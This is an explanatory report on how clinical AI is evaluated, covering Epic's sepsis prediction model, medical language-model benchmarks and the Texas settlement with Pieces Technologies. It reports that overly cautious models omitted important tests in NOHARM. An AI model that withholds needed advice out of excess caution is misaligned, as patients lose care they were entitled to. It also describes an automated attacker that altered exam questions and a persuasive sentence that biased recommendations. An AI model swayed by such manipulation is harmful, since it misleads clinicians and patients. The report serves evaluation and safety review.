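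The model classified roughly 80 per cent of hospitalisations correctly, based on the study's sensitivity of 33 per cent and specificity of 83 per cent. MedCity News (2021) and other outlets put the figure at about 63 per cent, mistaking the model's AUROC of 0.63 for the share of patients it classified correctly. A program that never raised an alert would have been right about 93 per cent of hospitalisations, so a committee can safely ignore any claim that a sepsis tool is "right" in a certain percentage of cases.

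Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh's team used a definition closer to the federal ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Epic replied that the study left out the tuning a hospital does before using the model.

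University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of about 77,000 adults at the same hospital. It suggested that version 1 could look accurate by using information recorded only after doctors already suspected sepsis, such as antibiotic orders. An alert that comes after the antibiotics improves the score but doesn't help the patient. When the researchers counted only the predictions made before treatment, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a similar problem in two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes and the sensitivity was 14.7 per cent.

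Version 1's accuracy also varied a good deal between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results from 11 sites into an average score of 0.65, with single sites between 0.54 and 0.72. Version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

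### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

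| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded early | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median warning time (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

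MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds differed even more than the AUROCs. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its staff would have missed many more cases than staff at Emory, even though both used the same product, and the software would not have shown an error.

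Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count was not yet available, because those scores are unreliable. This excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour, who made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60 per cent of the remaining cases, or 42 per cent of the total. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have recognised the sepsis without software. Still, a committee that reads "60 per cent sensitivity" is unlikely to guess that the figure leaves out nearly a third of cases.

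The clearest finding is that version 2 did better than version 1 on the same patients, at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. Version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7 to 14 per cent. Version 2 also depends less on doctors having acted first. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, culture or lactate order, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. (Lactate is a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.) Dutta and colleagues also saw no drop for predictions made before cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC in their hospitals was only 0.75 before the first lactate order. The comparison gives the more than 100 organisations still running version 1 in August 2025 a good reason to change.

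The definition of a case remains a weakness of all this work. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same patients with three standard definitions of sepsis and obtained AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as a case only if staff took cultures and gave antibiotics. Sepsis that the software and the staff both miss, and that nobody ever treats, is the worst outcome a warning system can contribute to, but under this definition it counts as a true negative (no sepsis and no alert) and raises the system's specificity.

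Live alerts can also distort the count in the other direction. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders can make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, but they found that sepsis rates did not change when version 2 replaced version 1, which makes a large effect unlikely.

### One model, the same admissions, three scores

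Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 without showing its scores to staff. They then calculated its AUROC in three ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations and got 0.86, 0.62 and 0.53.

The figure of 0.86 comes from the usual method, which gives each hospitalisation a single score. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay.

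This inflates the model's measured accuracy, because the researcher has to know when the sepsis began in order to choose the score. Suppose a patient sets off false alarms on Monday and Tuesday, then develops sepsis on Thursday. Only Thursday's score counts, so the false alarms are ignored. A nurse who gets Monday's alert doesn't have this hindsight and wants to know whether the patient is about to become septic. The model also had little time to be wrong about patients without sepsis, who went home after a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it.

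Tuttle and colleagues went through each hospital stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for every hour after admission and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62. The PPV fell from 14.5 to 4 per cent, which means 24 false alerts for every true one instead of about six.

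Part of this fall comes from removing the hindsight. Another part, probably a large one, comes from the hourly method, which compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Sepsis and high scores both cluster around arrival, and 72 per cent of the cases began within 12 hours. When all predictions are pooled, a model's measured accuracy rises simply because it gives higher scores to new arrivals.

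It also gives a lot of weight to hours when very few patients developed sepsis. In their supplement, Tuttle and colleagues list 10,063 patients still in hospital and free of sepsis at 12 hours, of whom 41 developed it in the next eight hours. A rough interpolation from their counts suggests that about three quarters of the weight falls after the first 12 hours. So the 0.62 mostly describes patients who have been in hospital for some time, and quoting it as the model's performance in an emergency department would be unfair.

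Other researchers found much smaller drops when they scored individual predictions instead of patients. Dutta and colleagues' score fell from 0.89 to 0.84 with the same eight-hour window. Wong and colleagues, with a four-hour window, got 0.75 to 0.86 across their sites, at most 0.07 below the per-visit figures. Both groups had a locally trained model, and both seem to have pooled their predictions across the stay. The published figures don't show how much of the difference from Tufts is due to local training and how much to pooling.

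Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a while so that staff do not get the same warning every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by ignoring all predictions for eight hours after each alert. This produced the lowest figure, 0.53, and average sensitivity dropped to 7 per cent. Suppose the software flags a patient at noon and sepsis begins at 10 p.m. The noon alert counts as false because it came more than eight hours ahead. At 6 p.m. sepsis is close enough for an alert to count as correct, but the software is muted until 8 p.m., so the prediction at 6 p.m. counts as a miss.

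That number depends partly on how the predictions are scored. If the software alerts at noon and sepsis begins at five, the noon alert counts as true, but the muted predictions at one, two and three o'clock seem to count as misses, even though the nurse has already been alerted. Muting is a real danger when the nurse checked the patient at noon, found nothing and received no further alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts in their data. Muting affects both the burden on staff, which they studied, and the timing of warnings, which Tuttle and colleagues studied. A hospital that turns it on needs a rule for who checks the patient again before the eight hours are up.

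### How far local tuning answers the criticism

The Tufts hospitals used the standard version of the model, without retraining it on their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues think retraining would probably have improved the results. Their study is therefore limited evidence about a hospital that has retrained the model, though the three methods would still give three different results there.

Epic had argued for tuning in April 2026, when a spokesperson responded to the review by Patel and colleagues in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The spokesperson said that the review consisted largely of studies of first-generation models, that the current sepsis model has tuning built in, and that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally. The first point is correct for sepsis because the average of 0.65 comes entirely from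 version 1. It is therefore a mistake to quote that average against the current model. The four-site study also supports Epic's claim that version 2 can perform well after tuning.

But every site had tuned the model, so the study cannot show how much tuning contributed to that performance. The sites still differed after tuning, needing thresholds from 14 to 37. At every site, at least 74 per cent of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. A convincing test would run the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, which none of these studies did.

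Tuning also takes data and staff. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 visits from five months. A small hospital might need a decade to record that many, and small independent hospitals are already the least likely to test their models. Local tuning is sound advice, but it leaves hospitals without engineers to do work that Epic's engineers would otherwise do.

### What happens after the alert

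These scores can help a committee choose a product and set a threshold. They show that version 2 ranks patients who will develop sepsis above most of those who won't, and that it does so better than version 1. They also give a fair estimate of how many alerts a ward will get, if they were calculated on that ward's patients.

The harm to patients depends on what staff do with the alerts. In the worked example, staff get 1,404 alerts per 10,000 admissions, counting only one for each patient. If each check takes ten minutes, they spend about 200 hours on people who do not have sepsis. The AUROC does not measure whether staff check the thousandth patient as carefully as the first. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a survey from January 2026, found that many trainee doctors considered their sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. Doctors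 who feel that way will probably dismiss some true alerts along with the false ones.

The 125 patients without an alert may be in more danger if nurses have come to wait for one, but the sensitivity is 62 per cent either way. The researchers who tested the children's model warn that a tool with low sensitivity may give a false sense of security and delay a doctor's assessment.

Researchers have to track patients' outcomes to find out whether a warning system helps them, and there is little such evidence for Epic's models. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study showing a possible improvement in outcomes. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after a hospital introduced alerts, but the researchers identified cases from billing codes. A hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even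 if care doesn't improve.

A newer study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, covers 14,254 hospital stays over four months after one health system switched on Epic's alerts in August 2024. Mortality was 1.21 per cent, compared with the 1.82 per cent that the researchers' models predicted without alerts. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, which is encouraging because false alarms could lead to needless treatment. But the difference in mortality is implausibly large. It amounts to a third fewer deaths from all causes, and only about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death among patients with sepsis. It is more likely that the patients or their care changed in other ways during those months, particularly as the rate of sepsis also fell.

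Randomised trials are more trustworthy, because chance decides which patients get the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes one with 598 sepsis patients in an emergency department. About half received standard care. For the rest, the record system displayed a sepsis flag and automatically notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours with standard care. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 against 22.5). The trial cannot separate the effect of the flag from the effect of the pharmacist, who could chase up the antibiotics while the doctor was busy. A hospital that used the same software without the pharmacist might see less benefit, but the software's AUROC would be the same.

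## Benchmark scores for medical language models

Researchers can check the number a sepsis model produces by waiting to see whether the patient develops sepsis. The large language models in note-writing tools and conversational assistants produce text, and no later event shows for certain whether a page of advice was good, so developers test these models on benchmarks. The scores are often very high, and suppliers quote them.

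### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

Benchmark builders start by collecting cases. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, has multiple-choice questions based on US medical licensing exams. OpenAI's HealthBench has open-ended health questions that 262 physicians developed.

The builders then fix what counts as a good answer. In MedQA it is one of the lettered options. In HealthBench it is a rubric, a list of things the answer should do or avoid, such as sending the patient to the emergency department or not prescribing antibiotics. A program can mark the letters, while doctors or, increasingly, another language model mark the free text. The score is an average:

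Score = points earned ÷ points available

The choice of cases can largely determine a benchmark's result. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 131 prompts that had already made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 go wrong every time. They found false medical statements or other factual errors in 62.6 per cent of answers from proprietary models and 72.5 per cent of answers from open-source models. These figures are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often they make errors on everyday questions.

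Averaging then hides how bad the errors are. Take two invented models that each answer 1,000 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong, with no effect on care | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong, leading to a needless test or visit | 28 | 20 |
| Wrong, could kill or disable the patient | 2 | 40 |
| Score | 90% | 90% |

Model B makes 20 times as many of the errors a safety committee most wants to avoid, yet it gets the same score as model A. The builders could give severe errors more weight. If a needless visit counts as 1 and a possible death as 100, model A has 228 points of harm and model B has 4,020. These totals separate the two models, but somebody has to choose the weight of 100, because test data can't supply it. In a weighted total, avoiding 100 needless visits also offsets one possible death, a trade that few committees would accept if asked directly.

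### NOHARM: counting harmful advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that counts harmful recommendations instead of correct answers. They chose 100 of 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties. In these consultations, a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a real patient. For the 100 cases, they listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a particular antibiotic.

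Three physicians independently judged whether each action's benefit outweighed its harm, and how badly the patient might suffer if a doctor took a wrong action or omitted a right one. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed, so the count of severe errors is conservative.

The researchers then tested 31 models and compared them with a dummy program that reassured every patient and recommended nothing else:

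| | Severe errors over 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 11.8 | 8.7% |
| Worst result | 40.1 | 22.2% |
| Reassurance only | 29 | 28.6% |

The five models with the fewest severe errors were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and LiSA 1.0, which looks up answers in a clinical reference library. o4-mini and GPT-4o mini made the most. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

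Wu and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was potentially more harmful than following any of the models. This holds for the share of cases with a severe error, but the worst models made more severe errors in total than the do-nothing baseline, because they made several in the same case. Even a benchmark designed around harm can therefore rank the weakest models as better or worse than doing nothing, depending on which measure is used.

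Omissions made up 76.6 per cent of the severe errors. Typically, a model failed to recommend an important test, and advice with a test missing can still read well. The benchmark's design accounts for part of this share, since omissions would make up 63.9 per cent of the severe errors of a program that picked actions at random, but the models' share was still higher than chance would explain.

This makes excessive caution dangerous too. OpenAI's o3-mini was the least likely to recommend actions of doubtful value, but it recommended everything important in only 28.2 per cent of cases, the lowest share of any model. When the researchers changed the instructions to make the models less cautious, GPT-5's advice became safer, but advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less cautious to begin with, became more harmful. A supplier that tells its model to "avoid harm at all costs" may therefore be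 making its advice less safe.

NOHARM's overall Safety score is itself an average, with a cap on each case:

Case safety = 1 − min(S, weighted harm in the case) ÷ S

Here S is the weight of one severe error. A case with three severe errors loses no more points than a case with one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest Safety score, 69.5 per cent, and o1-mini the lowest, 46.1 per cent. A committee should ask for the counts behind these scores, because the scores don't show how many patients the advice could seriously hurt.

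Wu and colleagues compared these Safety scores with scores on five well-known benchmarks. Safety correlated significantly with two of them, GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions (0.61), and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers (0.64). Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in Safety that the benchmark can account for, about 37 and 41 per cent. MedQA, the only medical benchmark of the five, had no significant correlation with Safety. The study included so few models that it could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but its results don't support a supplier who offers a MedQA score as evidence of safe advice.

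Ten internal medicine doctors also answered some of the cases, using their normal reference sources but no AI. The best model beat them by 9.7 points on Safety, and the doctors beat the weakest models by 19.2. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers picked the best of 31 after seeing the results and had used eight language models, including some of those they tested, to draw up the list of possible actions. Even so, a committee cannot assume that its doctors would give safer advice without AI.

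Another benchmark scores safety separately from effectiveness and gives more weight to questions with more serious consequences. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 2,069 open-ended questions. The models averaged 54.7 per cent for safety and 62.3 per cent for effectiveness, and did 13.3 per cent worse in high-risk scenarios. MedGPT, a medical model from the Chinese company Medlinker, came first by a wide margin, and several of the researchers work for Medlinker.

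In the detailed results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than 0.37 out of 1 on any of the 30 criteria, and got 0.01 for spotting fatal drug interactions. A fault in the testing or marking seems more likely than a general-purpose model of that generation being that poor at the task. Such a fault would have lowered the six-model average, so the 54.7 per cent deserves little trust.

### Changes that raise accuracy more than safety

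Suppliers often improve a product by letting the model search a medical reference before it answers. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such changes make answers safer as well as more accurate. Its benchmark, RadSaFE-200, has 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked wrong options in advance as high-risk if they could plausibly lead to real harm, delay or serious mismanagement when a doctor acted on them.

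The researchers ran 34 models from seven families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, MedGemma, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-OSS) under several conditions. They also counted "dangerous overconfidence", where a model picks a risky wrong option and sticks to it when asked the same question repeatedly. The averages were:

| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
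|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Results of a simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search raised accuracy from 73.5 to 78.1 per cent but left dangerous overconfidence unchanged. It was more accurate than the simple search but produced slightly more high-risk errors, so a buyer who chose between the two on accuracy would pick the one with the worse safety figures. Filling the model's input with as many retrieved passages as it could hold raised accuracy only to 74.0 per cent and increased the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds.

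The explanation written by clinicians helped most, but hospitals can't buy it, because the clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote it. It represents the best that a perfect search could achieve.

The study's title overstates the divergence. In all five rows, between 40 and 47 per cent of the wrong answers were high-risk, so dangerous errors fell roughly in line with errors in general. The two search methods also differ little. On 200 questions, the gap is one or two questions per model for high-risk errors and about five for overconfidence. A system with 94 per cent accuracy will probably make fewer dangerous errors than one with 74 per cent, but accuracy is a poor guide when two products are a few points apart, as competing products often are.

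A doctor also cannot rely on the model's consistency to expose bad answers. With the multi-step search, the models' confidence, meaning how consistently they repeated an answer, averaged 96.8 per cent when they were right and 93.0 per cent when they made a high-risk error.

### What happens when someone alters the questions

A high score may also depend on the exact form of the questions. Pan and colleagues gave 16 models ordinary MedQA questions, and the median score was 86 per cent. When they told the models that more than one option could be correct, the median fell to 80 per cent. For each model, they also took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and ran an automated attacker on them.

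The attacker was a program built on language models that could alter a question in six ways. For example, it could reverse the question to ask which treatment is *not* suitable, or insert a measurement that no living patient could have. It could also add options, irrelevant stories or misleading hints. The attacker read each reply and had up to five rounds to make the model fail.

The median model failed on 94 per cent of the questions it had previously got right, and the most robust, o4-mini, failed on 69 per cent. MCML (2026), a Munich research centre with which some of the researchers are affiliated, wrote that "High scores on static medical exams are an illusion" when it announced the study's publication in *Nature Health*.

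That goes too far. The 94 per cent is the share of questions on which a determined attacker succeeded at least once, and a doctor using the software normally is not trying to trick it. Suppose each round has a chance *p* of fooling the model and the rounds are independent. The chance of at least one failure in five rounds is then:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

With p = 0.21, this comes to 69 per cent, which is o4-mini's result. A model that withstands four out of five single attempts would therefore still fail on most questions in this test. The calculation is only a rough guide because the real attacker learned from each reply. Most other models failed within three rounds. Doctors would presumably fall for some of these tricks too.

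The results for each alteration are more useful to a committee than the total, because some of the alterations occur in ordinary work. Records contain misplaced decimal points, and patients tell long stories with the important symptom in the middle. Reversing a question made the models answer wrongly 60 per cent of the time on average, which is worrying because clinical software may have to answer questions like "Which of these drugs should I avoid?"

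In a separate test using clinical scenarios, the researchers added one sentence designed to sway the model, such as an appeal to authority. This produced biased recommendations in 81 per cent of cases. Changing details such as the patient's ethnicity, housing or income did so in 24 per cent. Referral letters often contain other doctors' opinions, so a hospital could sensibly test the effect of adding such sentences to its own cases before buying a model.

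### How far exam scores predict clinical performance

Benchmark scores are still somewhat useful for predicting how well models do on clinical tasks. In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 168 studies that each compared at least three language models on clinical tasks, and checked whether the models with higher benchmark scores also did better on those tasks. For MedQA, the best predictor, the Spearman correlation was 0.59.

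Spearman's measure compares two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With three models, swapping two adjacent models lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5. The tasks in these studies averaged only 3.6 models each, so a ρ of 0.59 means the ranking is usually about right but fairly often has a pair of models in the wrong order.

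Kim and Yoon describe the tasks as real-world clinical performance, which is generous. Two thirds of the 702 results came from multiple-choice questions, and more than three quarters came from written vignettes, quizzes or board exams. To a large extent the study measures how well one exam predicts another. The breakdown by task is more informative:

| Task | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 |
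| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 |

Some of these values rest on very few tasks (five for treatment, seven for answering patients), so the exact figures are uncertain, but their order makes sense. MedQA is a fair guide to whether a model knows medicine, but not to whether a note-writing tool will pick out the penicillin allergy from a conversation, which requires extracting information.

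The correlation also includes both strong and weak models, from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which ranked highest, to small open models from 2023. A score that separates those two groups may not help to choose between current products that all get more than 90 per cent.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

The most impressive recent results come from tests in which the model has to gather information itself. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* also gives the results for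 325 emergency patients, 80.3 per cent against 46.8 per cent.

Most of the diagnostic accuracy came from the underlying model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9 per cent of the hard cases right without the panel. The panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost of testing by about $3,000 per case, from $8,400. It raised the score of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, from 46.4 to nearly 69 per cent.

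*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the simulation ran. The doctor or AI got two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask for everything else. A second language model, o4-mini, held the full case file and released a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone ordered a test that was not in the published case, o4-mini made up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. A third model, o3, compared the final diagnosis with the published one and accepted it if it would have led to largely the same treatment.

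Physicians reviewed 508 of the replies from the model given the file, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and found none that revealed the diagnosis. This set-up is much better than multiple choice, because a model that doesn't ask about travel isn't told that the patient has been abroad.

The human baseline is less reliable. In the 2025 version, physicians scored 20 per cent on the journal's cases, so their result depends heavily on which doctors take part and under what conditions. The *Science* comparison included neither specialists nor teams, though hospitals would normally call on them for such cases. The journal's cases are also public, so some may have been in a model's training data. The emergency results lessen this concern because the cases came from a database of hospital records instead of published puzzles, and the system still led by more than 30 points.

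The study also can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for a biopsy, because the journal's patients all had a disease notable enough to publish and the emergency patients were all ill enough to be admitted. The simulated patient answered in clinical language and was never confused, embarrassed or in too much pain to talk. A correct diagnosis also doesn't show that the treatment would be safe.

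Using real patient records makes a test somewhat more like clinical practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study published in *Science* in April that included real cases from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. OpenAI's o1 matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis at several points between a patient's arrival and admission, but staff had already examined the patients and recorded their findings. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This would test how well a model questions real people, which neither published study did.

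### From the model to the person using it

Members of the public may get far worse results from a model than the model achieves alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study of 1,298 people. Each participant read a medical scenario and decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

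| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People given a model did no better than the control group on either measure. They left out important symptoms in their messages to the model, and they did not always recognise the right condition when the model mentioned it.

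A rough calculation shows why a better model may not help much. Suppose 70 per cent of users supply the necessary facts, the model is right 95 per cent of the time when it has them, and 60 per cent of users then act on the right suggestion. If we ignore users who would have made the right choice without the model, the success rate is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 40 per cent. Raising the model's accuracy to 99 per cent increases this only to 42 per cent. Getting 90 per cent of users to supply the facts instead would increase it to 51 per cent.

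All three models are from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details, which would help with the first of those factors. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better or worse. The result applies most directly to assistants for patients, because doctors know which facts to type in, although a tired doctor may still leave some out. Bean and colleagues also tested patients simulated by a language model, but the results did not predict how well real people would do. A supplier's test with simulated users is therefore a weak substitute for watching 20 patients use the product.

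For a patient-facing assistant, choosing the right level of care (the second row of the table) matters more than naming the condition (the first row). A man having a heart attack needs to be told to call an ambulance more than he needs a diagnosis. Even when tested without human users, the models chose the right level of care little more than half the time. A supplier could truthfully have quoted the 94.9 per cent score for naming conditions without mentioning this weaker result.

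### The assumptions between a high score and safe use

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital an assistant that advises junior doctors on the wards at night, and quotes a MedQA score of 95 per cent in its brochure. The hospital's committee would have to make many assumptions to conclude from this score that the assistant is safe there.

Using a benchmark score to judge a product assumes that the product is the same system that was tested. Suppliers add instructions and search tools to a model, and they may replace the model later. In the radiology study, the condition under which a model ran accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model's family for only 8 per cent. A score for the bare model is therefore weak evidence about a product built on it, and the committee should ask for results from the version it would get.

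A hospital that relies on a benchmark score has to assume that the test cases resemble its own. Even NOHARM, which uses cases from real patients, covers mostly non-urgent questions from outpatient care, and Wu and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to people in hospital. The ranking of models can also change with the kind of case. When Pan and colleagues moved from MedQA to HealthBench, GPT-4o fell considerably in the ranking and MedGemma rose.

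A benchmark's reference answers also have to be right for the hospital that will use the model. NOHARM's reference answers reflect practice in academic medical centres. "Refer to a specialist this week" may be correct at Stanford but impossible in a rural hospital, where the doctor needs to know what to do until the patient can see one.

The remaining 5 per cent of answers then have to be either harmless or easy to catch. A second model may miss them, because models tend to fail on the same questions. On the 15 most dangerous questions in RadSaFE-200, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer when given only the question. A vote among three models did no better than the best of the three. Wu and colleagues had more success when models from different companies reviewed and revised one another's advice. The best three-model combinations scored 8 points higher on Safety than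 the best single models, though part of that gain may come from having many more combinations to choose from. The two findings are compatible because revision lets a later model add a missing test, which a vote between fixed options does not allow.

The committee also has to assume that a junior doctor at 3 a.m. will enter the facts that the exam question would have supplied, and will notice when the assistant's answer is wrong. MedQA scores don't measure either of these. The hospital can test both by giving a few of its doctors realistic cases, some with a wrong answer from the assistant, and seeing what they do.

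Even if all of this holds, someone still has to weigh the remaining risk against that of current practice on those wards, where a junior doctor may be guessing because the consultant is asleep. The best models did better than generalists in NOHARM, which is an argument for using the assistant. Rejecting it over a few severe errors, without asking how many the hospital's own staff make, would not protect patients.

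## Claims that serious errors are rare

Some suppliers publish a benchmark score and also state how often their product makes a dangerous mistake. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a figure the Texas attorney general did not believe. A committee that accepted it could reasonably decide to spend little time on invented diagnoses.

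### The Texas settlement

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His announcement, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), states that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. It alleges that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived those hospitals. Paxton relied on a 1973 consumer protection law, which concerns misleading sales claims, not medical safety.

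The settlement runs for five years. According to Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024), Pieces must either disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy measure it uses in marketing or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also give customers documents on its products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses. Pieces paid no fine, although the law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to National Law Review.

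Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate". Pieces also objected, in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and that the industry has no common way to grade hallucinations in hospital summaries.

Both objections have some merit. Paxton's press release gives no error rate of its own, and his office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated, so the case doesn't establish how often the software made severe errors. There is also no common grading scheme, but that is a good reason to make each company publish its own definitions.

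### What Pieces counted

Pieces does not seem to have published its definition of "severe" or the denominator of its error rate. Hospitals may have seen both in their contracts, since the company said it guaranteed its low rate contractually. The best public evidence about the denominator is a press release (Pieces Technologies, 2023) in which the chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, predicts "less than 1 error in 1 million summaries generated". This suggests that the company divided severe errors by the number of summaries.

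The same release gives the rate at that time as "<.001" in one place and "less than 0.1%" in another, both of which mean less than one in 1,000. The advertisements that Paxton challenged claimed less than 0.001 per cent, which is 100 times lower. Pieces may have improved its software that much in about a year, and Amarasingham said that the rate was improving rapidly. But the lower figure could also have come from someone adding a per cent sign to "<.001", and outsiders can't tell which happened without the counts.

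The company also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. This is the same limit as the one given for the severe hallucination rate, below one per 100,000, and it is unclear how a critical hallucination differed from a severe one.

A Pieces spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company checks for errors by picking summaries at random and having a second AI compare them with the medical record. The second AI flags any summary that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews and corrects the flagged summaries. By this account, no physician reads the unflagged ones, so a severe error that the second AI misses is not counted.

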